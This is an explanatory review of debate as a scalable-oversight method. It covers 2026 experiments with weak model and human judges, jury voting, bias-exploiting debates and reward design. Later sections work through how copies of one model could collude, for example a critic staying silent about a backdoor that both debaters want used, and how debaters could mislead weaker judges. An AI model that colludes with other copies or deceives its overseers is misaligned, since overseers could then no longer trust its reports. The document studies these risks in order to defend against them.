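Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for identifying correct answers and the F1 for identifying incorrect ones. Suppose 74 of 100 programs are correct. One judge accepts all 100, and another accepts 58 of the correct programs and 10 of the 26 incorrect ones. Both judges are 74 per cent accurate. But the judge that accepts everything has an F1 of 0.85 on correct programs and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.43. The other judge has F1s of 0.82 and 0.55, for a macro-F1 of 0.68.

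*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three sets of hard mathematics problems. The table gives the macro-F1 for all eight combinations of models and tasks. In the "answer alone" column, the judge reads only the proposer's answer.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
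| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
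| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings. It made no measurable difference for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair, although the experiment could have missed gains of up to about 3 to 5 points.

The critic mostly helped judges reject wrong answers. After reading the critic's opening, the larger Qwen judge accepted 35 percentage points fewer of the wrong programs than when it read the answer alone, and 2 points more of the right ones. The Opus judge, when working alone, had instead rejected too many right answers. With the critic's help, it accepted 33 points more of the right answers, but also 9 points more of the wrong ones.

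On code, debate's advantage over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair depended heavily on the prompt and the judge. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own check. Without those instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 7.3. With the original prompt and a judge as strong as the debaters, the advantage was 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9, which could be chance. Debate's score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, so the advantage shrank because consultancy improved. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pair. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt.

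On mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 6.4 for gpt-oss. But consultancy did worse than showing the judge the answer alone, apparently because the consultant's defence persuaded the judge to accept wrong answers. Compared with the answer alone, full debate raised the larger Qwen judge's score by only about 5 points, left the gpt-oss judge's almost unchanged and lowered the smaller Qwen judge's by 5. Developers should always include the answer alone in such comparisons, since it takes the least compute.

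### When the answer key is unreliable

The mathematics problems have another weakness as a test, because the answer key covers only the final number. In a pilot debate about sharing out sweets among 25 students, the critic declared the derivation sound, but comparing the proposer's answer of 300 with the key showed that it was wrong. In another debate, the critic let an unproved step through, but its approval counts as a success under the answer key because the final number was right.

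Faulty test cases can make debate look much worse than it is. One problem in BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, requires a series of dates that includes both the first and last day. The series for 1 to 10 January should have ten dates, but the test was written for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten and the judge agreed with them, so the test counted its verdicts as wrong. In earlier experiments by Elasky and colleagues on the uncorrected benchmark, judges appeared to accept 90 per cent of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they read the answer alone. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, having found problems in 57 per cent of its 1,140 tasks in a largely automated review.

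### What the critic and the judge each need to do

A critic can only help if it tells right answers from wrong ones better than the judge does alone. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. In the three pairings that gained from debate, judges who saw the critic's argument scored within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, so the critic's ability was close to a ceiling for the judge.

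The judge also has to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues counted how often judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through their own check. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 82 per cent in consultancy to 31 per cent in debate, and the smaller Qwen judge's fell from 67 to 53 per cent. With a critic present, these two judges often just summarised what the debaters had said. Each rate comes from 51 to 89 verdicts and could be off by 10 points or more, but an error of that size would not explain the drop for gpt-oss.

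The experiment had only five pairings, and in the two that failed, the critic had no advantage and the judge stopped checking. The results therefore can't show which problem mattered more, or whether a better critic would have prevented the failures even with a judge that doesn't check.

Even a judge that usually checks can make a mistake by following the critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases the judge got right) when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong.

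| Debaters / judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

The researchers suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, although the prompts told the judges to verify the answer for themselves. The larger Qwen judge's 98 per cent checking rate in code debates seems to contradict this, but that rate covers only correct verdicts, and a judge's own check may use only the examples that the debaters chose.

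The table probably exaggerates the critic's influence, because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would make more mistakes anyway. To measure the influence properly, a developer should compare the judge's verdicts on the same problems with and without the critic, looking separately at the problems where the critic is wrong.

### Whether the debaters need to reply

Letting the debaters answer each other made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found almost no difference when they cut debates from three rounds to one. For a one-off check, a developer can probably save money by showing the judge the answer and a single critique.

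Refutation may still help, because the critic's opening already replies to the proposer's answer. More argument without an independent check didn't help. On code, Elasky and colleagues tried two consultants who each wrote and defended their own solution without seeing the other's. This made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

The type of problem may also explain why replies added so little. One failing input settles an argument about a program. In the debate theorems that use many rounds, the rounds narrow a dispute too large for anyone to check directly, and none of these experiments had such a dispute. Rebuttals might also matter more in training, where debaters could learn to write openings that mislead unless someone answers them.

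### How large a gap debate can bridge

Debate seems to work best with judges that are weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. Kenton's weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and Elasky's weakest, Qwen3-4B, gained nothing over reading the question or the answer alone, at least when they could see all the information. Judges as strong as the debaters also have little to gain. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that a narrow gap in strength between debaters and judges may partly explain its mixed results with proprietary models as judges.

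Oversight also gets harder as the gap between the overseer and the stronger system widens. In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in Elo ratings, but success fell in all four games as the stronger system improved. Even if debate is the best of these methods, a developer can't assume that a judge who can oversee today's debaters will be able to oversee better ones.

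A cooperative exchange may suit very weak judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, this beat debate by an average of 6.3 per cent for the weakest judge, but did worse by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for the two stronger judges. The researchers suggest that a weak judge can check an agreed explanation more easily than it can choose between two sophisticated arguments. However, advisers with the same blind spot may agree on the same mistake.

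All of Elasky's tasks also have answers that a program can check, but the work developers most want help overseeing rarely does. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) reported in November that debate gave little or no benefit over a lone judge in detecting flawed research (*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*).

### Objections to the 2026 results

In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges who say yes and no in balanced proportions. Consultancy makes judges say yes more often, so debate could score higher even if its judge were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

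Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge accepted 79 per cent of programs after a debate and 86 per cent after a consultancy. Accepting programs at random at those rates would have given scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about one point, but they observed a gap of 14 points.

They also recalculated the results using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A judge that guesses at random scores about 50 per cent, however often it accepts an answer. Debate still beat consultancy in the same five of the eight combinations, by 5.8 to 14.3 points.

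Michael was still right that the choice of measure matters. For the larger Qwen pair on mathematics, the gain is 15.5 points in macro-F1, 6.3 in balanced accuracy and only 2.5 in ordinary accuracy. The reply answers the objection that the benefit is an illusion, but the accuracy figures are the right ones for comparing these results with older studies.

Michael also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an opponent, and that the set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The authors accepted that their debates are not adversarial and said they want to test both cooperative and zero-sum versions in training.

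This limits what the experiments can establish about safety. Testing with a critic that tries to be accurate can show whether a second opinion helps, but not whether the judge would withstand a debater trying to deceive it. Kenton's assigned debaters did have to argue for false answers, but developers had trained those models to be honest, which may have made them bad at lying. Neither experiment tests the situation that worries safety researchers most, in which a skilled debater has a reason to mislead a judge who can see everything but understands less than the debater does.

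Another commenter noted that the critic and judge in every debate came from the same model family, which could push the results either way. A judge might follow arguments from its own family more easily, or it might share the critic's blind spots. The authors thought shared blind spots were the more likely problem and promised to run debates across families within days. They may have done so, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

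Those results would help test the claim that a critic has to be better than the judge, since an equally good critic could still help if it made different mistakes from the judge's. The gpt-oss critic was about as good as its judge on code and didn't help. The two models may have missed the same errors, the judge may have stopped checking, or both.

Part of the missing experiment would take little compute. When Elasky and colleagues tested a stronger judge on code, they kept the old transcripts and reran only the final verdicts. Doing the same with judges from other model families would take about 1,000 new verdicts per format for each judge. Testing a critic from another family would also require new critiques, but if rebuttals add nothing, one critique per problem would be enough.

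## Using people as judges, alone or in juries

Human judges don't belong to a model family, so they can't favor debaters from their own. They can still share errors with the debaters, because models learn from text that people wrote and may pick up the same popular misconceptions. A debater can also win by exploiting a judge's beliefs and habits of thought.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that AI researchers need to study the judges as well as the models. They think debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. If a judge will drop a prejudice once somebody points it out, an honest debater can win by doing so, and the verdict will be fairer than the one the judge would have reached alone. But if the judge welcomes anything that confirms the prejudice, the debaters will learn to appeal to it. On this view, debate helps when the judge's ability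 is above some level and does harm when it is below. Irving and Askell call this only an intuition, and say the level may vary a lot between questions.

Language models couldn't yet hold a proper debate in 2019, so the two authors proposed experiments with people as the judge and both debaters. The debaters would need practice, because honest debaters might beat novices only because the novices hadn't yet learned to lie well. In one informal trial, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson, who misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In the next trial, the judge could ask questions.

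Judges and debaters also made plain mistakes of this kind in later experiments. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues often ended debates too early. Khan and colleagues traced most wrong verdicts after debates to the honest debater, who had usually picked poor quotes.

### Beliefs recorded before the debate

Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recorded what 507 people believed before showing them any arguments. They chose ten technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror molecules, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false statement is that the United States paid for exploratory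 research and then decided such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever existed will tend to choose the false statement.

Participants first gave their general belief about the topic, and about half of them were right. They then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending an assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words. They didn't know what the judge believed.

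The table gives the share of correct choices before and after. In the last row, the final question was about a different statement on the same topic.

| Format | People | All judges | Right general belief at the start | Wrong general belief at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
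| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% |

Debate improved accuracy on the same question (p = .028), but consultancy did not. The debates moved 19 people from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 the other way. The consultant corrected 16 people and misled 18, yet consultancy raised average confidence more (from 57 to 73) than debate did (from 58 to 68).

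The final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is less impressive than the gain. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points, so the judges could have scored this by guessing, and it isn't clearly higher than the 48.8 per cent after consultancy. The changes of answer are better evidence that the arguments helped. Of the people who started out wrong, 35 per cent switched, compared with 11 per cent of those who started out right. Judges who guessed again would have switched equally often in both groups.

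Most of the gain came from people with the wrong general belief, though even after the debate they were wrong more often than right. The study is too small to establish a gain in either group separately.

The evidence that people learned something they could apply to related questions is weak. Accuracy rose by about eight points, but not statistically significantly. Because people did about as well on a related question as on the one debated, Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval for that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so a substantial loss is also possible.

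Judges were somewhat more likely to be right when they were more confident after a debate. Of those who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61 per cent were right, compared with 74 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 increased accuracy to only 75 per cent and left 28 per cent of the verdicts. A developer could discard the unsure verdicts and run more debates, but this shouldn't be tried with consultancy, where people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

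No domain expert checked the statements. The researchers assigned the statements, so the debaters couldn't choose claims that people are especially likely to get wrong, as a debater trained to win might.

### Model judges reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to model judges. These are some of the results when the researchers didn't assign the judge any belief:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
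|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Claude Sonnet 4, a judge from the same model family as the debaters, may have become less accurate after debate. The comparison doesn't test whether the shared family was the cause, because the judges differ in many other ways, both debaters were Claude models, and Sonnet also lost accuracy after consultancy (from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent). A proper test would show the same judges debates between models from another developer.

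Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little to gain, while the small Gemma model may have been too weak to assess the arguments.

The researchers then used prompts to give models a right or wrong general belief. Among the models given a wrong belief, debate lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13 to 8 per cent and of GPT-5.2 from 17 to 6 per cent, but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4 to 20 per cent. People with a wrong belief had improved from 20 to 44 per cent. However, a prompted belief is a poor substitute for a real one. The researchers instructed the judge to answer from the assigned viewpoint and also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that stayed wrong may just have been following the first instruction.

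### Subjects on which people have taken sides

People probably hold their beliefs about mirror molecules loosely. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 instead. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who judged 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Someone with sound general views could still get such claims wrong. For example, a firm believer in masks could misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks.

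Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question the debaters. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent across 448 consultancies.

The paper reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and a non-significant 4.7 for sceptics. But debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The groups differed in their response to consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by about seven points and raised the sceptics' by five. Since the consultant had to defend a false answer half the time, the seven-point gain from before to after the debate is more useful than the advantage over consultancy.

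When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge gave in about half the time. Judges also came away overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25, so judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

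Rahman and colleagues also tried model judges with personas built to resemble the participants. After debate, these judges reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.8 per cent for model judges without personas. The prompted judges in the later study by Carro and colleagues showed no such advantage over people, so personas aren't a dependable fix.

### Trusting the model

Judges also have beliefs about the AI system they oversee. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, worry about judges who give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept whatever the model says. Such a judge can outscore both the model and an unaided person, but catches none of the model's errors on questions beyond the judge's own knowledge, which are the ones oversight is meant for.

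Experiments with assigned sides don't show how attractive it is to defer to the model. In ordinary use the model is usually right, so deferring to it looks like good judgment. Recchia and colleagues therefore compared their participants with the model alone. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to help answer hard questions. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People working with it were right 69 per cent of the time, or 73 per cent if they also saw one argument for each answer, so reading both sides did no better than copying the model.

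In a later experiment without debate, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong. A debate with replies might do better than these single arguments, and GPT-3.5 is an old model. But any trial of human judges should report the score a judge would get by always agreeing with the model.

### Debates written to exploit biases

In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether rhetoric could sway human judges when the evidence stayed the same (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*). They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judge read six turns: two openings that laid out the facts, two arguments and two rebuttals.

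The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases:

- **Anchoring** puts a chosen piece of information early, so that it colours what follows.
- **Verbosity** makes the case longer.
- **Fallacy oversight** relies on readers to miss faulty reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- **Pro-jargon** wraps the argument in technical or legal language.

Each of the four stories had one ordinary debate and two versions of each of the four manipulations for each side, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. After exclusions, there were 369 participants. Each read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, earning a small bonus if they were right.

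The manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). In an otherwise even debate, the manipulating side would win about 59 per cent of the time, and switching the manipulation to the other side would change each side's win rate by about 17 points. The estimates for single biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. The long versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some of the effect of verbosity may have come from the added substance.

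A typical debate full of jargon would probably have a smaller effect. Six language models judged the manipulated debates before any person read them. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and they rewrote the rest until they passed. Training would also favour whatever sways the judge, so this selection isn't unrealistic, but the measured effect size applies only to debates that had already swayed a model.

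The design also left out the main protection debate is supposed to offer, which is the opponent's chance to rebut manipulation. The researchers rewrote only the manipulating side and kept the opponent's original turns, so the opponent never said that an argument was a false dilemma or that the jargon meant nothing. The experiment is good evidence that people are vulnerable to these techniques, but much weaker evidence that the techniques would still work if the opponent replied to them.

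A reply that exposed the manipulation might help judges resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

The judges' overall accuracy is more worrying, as it was barely above chance. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, so they sided with the first speaker about 60 per cent of the time whether that speaker was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in all its versions, so the difference may partly reflect which suspects looked guilty.

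Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the rest. Asking every judge to go through the physical evidence first would be easy to try, although careful readers may just be both more accurate and more likely to mention that evidence.

### The case for juries

Several judges might be harder to sway than one. Irving and Askell point to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the voters already have. If seven independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 71 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, that figure falls to 29 per cent.

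Voudouris and colleagues argue that a diverse jury could protect against judge hacking. For example, if one of three jurors believes that 1 is prime, the other two can outvote them. Adding jurors averages out random mistakes but not shared ones, and a safe protocol has to withstand both, as Irving explains in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

This leaves several practical choices, such as whether to give confident jurors' votes more weight and whether to let jurors talk before they vote. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists both as open problems in its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. Carro and colleagues provide some early evidence on them.

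### Voting

To test voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had separately read the same debate into 72 groups of three and worked out how each group would have voted. With a simple majority, the groups were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence gave 45.8 and 65.3 per cent (p = .028 for both gains).

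Weighted voting gave the best result of any method in the study, but it did only slightly better than a simple majority, with 47 correct groups instead of 45. The 19-point gain is mostly further evidence that the debates helped, rather than an effect of voting, because the figures before the debate also come from votes. After the debate, individuals in the conditions that supplied the groups were right about 59 per cent of the time. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 63 per cent by majority vote, almost exactly what the groups achieved. Voting therefore seems to add a few points here, as the theorem predicts.

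Who sat on the jury mattered far more than how the researchers counted the votes. With weighted voting, juries in which most members began with the right general belief were right 86 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 44 per cent for juries in which most began with the wrong one. On a real question, nobody would know which kind of jury they had. Recording jurors' beliefs beforehand would at least show when a jury leans heavily one way, so the developer could add people from the other side.

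### Larger panels of models

Enlarging panels of model judges from three to seven members did not significantly change their accuracy. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 53.8 to 56.3 per cent under simple voting and from 55.3 to 62.1 per cent under weighted voting.

The design made this outcome likely. The researchers used prompts to give each judge a right or wrong belief, and built panels that split two to one or four to three. The majority held the wrong belief in half of the panels. If every judge sticks to its assigned belief, the panels are right exactly half the time, whatever their size. The result confirms the warning by Voudouris and colleagues that a vote preserves an error the majority shares, but it doesn't show what extra judges would add if their errors arose naturally.

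*SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges that marked answers right or wrong. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time. Of the ten possible juries of three drawn from the top five judges, the best was right 89.61 per cent of the time. It used three times the computation but gained only 0.06 percentage points, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes.

### What discussion does to a minority

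Letting jurors discuss a debate, so that one who has noticed something can tell the others, had no measurable benefit in Carro and colleagues' human groups. Two to four people who had read the same debate talked in a chat room for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Of 127 people, six switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one. In another condition, each person discussed the question with two models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose only from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could be chance.

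When panels of identical models had to reach consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent during the discussion (p = .022). Among panels with a correct majority, it fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Even when consensus was not required, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When it was required, the rates were 54 and 5 per cent.

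Across the panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though the correct ones had reported more confidence. In the three-judge panels that didn't need consensus, judges who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while judges who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest this may challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference wasn't significant once they allowed for confidence, and it concerns jurors persuading one another instead of debaters facing a judge.

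In mixed panels, by contrast, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = .006). Each panel had seven judges drawn from five models and given different demographic personas. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 28 per cent of the time. The study can't separate the effect of the different models from that of the personas.

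For now, a developer who uses a jury should collect the votes before the jurors talk to each other, and shouldn't require them to agree. If the jurors are varied, it may be worth taking a second vote after discussion and comparing it with the first. Carro and colleagues did not test independent voting by mixed panels of models, although Condorcet's theorem gives the most reason to try that arrangement.

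## Setting the rewards: opposed interests and collusion

Even a well-chosen jury relies mostly on what the debaters bring up. If the critic notices that the tree program accepts impossible sums but doesn't mention it, the jurors may never find out. Debaters that are copies of one model share knowledge, habits and whatever goals training has given them, so the critic's main reason to speak up is the reward.

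### A fixed total

In the 2026 training runs at Google DeepMind, Alice earns the share r of the judge's votes and Bob earns 1 − r. Suppose the two could agree on any plan in advance, even one that depends on coin tosses. Writing E for the average over many debates, every plan gives

E[r] + E[1 − r] = 1

If a plan raises Alice's average reward from 0.5 to 0.6, it lowers Bob's from 0.5 to 0.4. No agreement can raise both. The same holds when the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. It also holds when the judge is bad. If a judge always believes the first speaker, its verdicts are worthless, but the rewards still total 1.

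In self-play, one model produces both sides of the debate, so the training code has to assign a reward of r to Alice's words and 1 − r to Bob's. If the code assigned the combined reward to the whole transcript, that reward would always be 1 and the model would learn nothing from it. Similarly, if a model cared about the combined score of its copies, the score would give it no reason to hide or mention a flaw, because the total would be the same whichever copy won. Even a slight interest in something outside the score could then decide what it did.

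### Does repetition allow collusion?

The Delegation Risk Framework warns that debaters who meet repeatedly can learn to collude even in a zero-sum game. It cites the folk theorem, a game theory result about how players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. In its example, Alice argues badly in one debate and Bob in the next, so both keep a respectable winning record while the quality of the debates falls.

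The example fails if the rewards have a fixed total. Suppose Alice's and Bob's answers each contain a flaw, and each debater can either attack the other's answer or hold back criticism. The table gives Alice's reward first, then Bob's.

| | Bob attacks | Bob goes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attacks | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Alice goes easy | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If the debaters take turns going easy, each alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 and averages 0.5. They would also get 0.5 by attacking every time, so the pact gains them nothing. Whoever is due to lose can easily break it by attacking, which gets them 0.5 instead of 0.2. The other debater can't punish this. If Alice breaks the pact, the worst Bob can do is attack in every later debate, and she still gets 0.5 by attacking back.

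The general argument uses the value of a game, v, which is the average reward Alice can guarantee herself however Bob plays. In a game with a fixed total of 1, Bob can guarantee himself 1 − v. Over a series of debates, each can secure that average in every debate by ignoring the earlier ones. Since the two guarantees add up to the whole reward, each debater gets exactly its guaranteed amount in every equilibrium. The folk theorem covers only outcomes in which every player gets at least what it could guarantee alone, and here only one division of the reward meets that condition.

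If the series eventually ends, or if later debates count slightly less than earlier ones, the debaters must also play an equilibrium of the single debate each time. Otherwise, a debater who could gain by playing differently in one debate could take that gain and still secure the value of the game in all the others. *AI safety via debate* similarly concludes that letting debaters remember past debates doesn't change optimal play.

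A small gap remains because a debater that will lose whatever it says has nothing to gain from arguing. This is harmless when the opponent is right, but a critic may also give up on a valid objection because this judge never accepts objections of that type.

### When the debaters can both gain

Repetition matters once the debaters share an interest outside the score. Suppose the developer penalizes token use, so that attacking reduces the attacker's reward by 0.1.

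| | Bob attacks | Bob goes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Alice attacks | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Alice goes easy | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The total is now 0.8 when both attack and 1 when both go easy. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking but both do better if neither does. In a single debate they will still attack. In an open-ended series, each can threaten to attack in every later debate if the other attacks once. Breaking the pact then earns 0.7 once and 0.4 from then on, instead of 0.5 every time. If each debate counts δ times as much as the one before it, the pact holds when

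0.5 ≥ 0.7(1 − δ) + 0.4δ

which means that δ has to be at least two-thirds. If an attack cost more than 0.3, they wouldn't need a pact, because going easy would be the better choice even in a single debate.

A model can carry out a threat like this only if it has a record of earlier debates, and in ordinary self-play each debate starts afresh. The Delegation Risk Framework recommends one-off debates, which remove the threat, and random pairing, which does much less when every possible partner is a copy of the same model. A developer who lets debaters keep notes, or puts earlier transcripts in their context, turns the debates back into a repeated game.

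Debaters who share a goal can collude in a single debate. Suppose Alice can write either a sound program or one with a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker), and Bob can report a backdoor or stay silent. The judge gives the winner a reward of 0.9 and the loser 0.1. Both debaters want the program with the backdoor to be used, and they value that as much as an extra reward of 1.

| | Bob reports any backdoor | Bob stays silent |
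|---|---|---|
| Alice writes a sound program | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Alice adds a backdoor | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9, 1.1 |

Bob prefers silence because it gives him 1.1, while reporting the backdoor gives him 0.9, and Alice can count on his silence. He would report the backdoor if he valued it at less than 0.8, the difference between the scores for winning and losing. If he also cares about Alice's score, and gives it a weight of w relative to his own, that threshold falls to 0.8 × (1 − w). It is 0.4 when w is one half and zero when he cares about both scores equally. Copies of one model seem more likely than unrelated models to share a goal, and they may be more likely to care about each other's scores.

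Training affects these two examples differently. The token penalty is part of the reward, so training can strengthen any habit of going easy on each other that saves both debaters tokens. In the backdoor example, the debaters' shared goal is outside the reward. Each time Bob reports a backdoor, he gets a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.1, and training makes him more likely to report the next one, whatever he wants. Such a goal is therefore most likely to survive if Bob hardly ever reports a backdoor during training.

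### Reward rules compared

Developers have reasons to depart from a plain win or loss, and some of the alternatives keep the total fixed while others don't.

| Rule | What it gains | What both debaters then want |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores, a for Alice and −a for Bob | A losing debater has less reason to gamble | Nothing in common |
| A draw pays 0.5 each | The judge can admit that it can't decide | Nothing in common |
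| A draw pays 0.6 each | Less invented disagreement | To look evenly matched |
| Each debater pays for its own words | Shorter debates | To say little |
| The judge scores each debater separately | More detailed feedback | A generous judge |
| The critic also wins if it agrees and the judge accepts | Fewer invented objections | Approval of any answer |
| The mixed-sum rule of Elasky and colleagues | The critic can agree without profiting from it | To avoid a rejection after they agree |

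*AI safety via debate* suggests letting the judge award any score from −1 to 1, so that a debater who is behind doesn't gain from a gamble that lowers the expected score. The argument comes from Go, where a player who is behind may start a large fight, which worsens the expected final score but improves the chance of winning. In a debate, the gamble could be a search for a subtle argument that might turn out to matter, or it could be a lie. Graded scores require the judge to supply more information than the name of a winner. Counting several votes, as in the DeepMind runs, is an easy way to get it.

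If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, draws are safe only if they give each debater exactly 0.5. At 0.6 each, both debaters gain by appearing equally convincing. At 0.4 each, they do better by tossing a coin beforehand to decide who loses on purpose, which gives each an average of 0.5. The 2018 paper offers an alternative to draws for questions that are too hard. A debater may claim that nobody can settle the question within the debate, and it wins only if that claim holds up against the opponent's objections. This still leaves one winner, but the judge must not accept the claim so readily that every debate ends with it.

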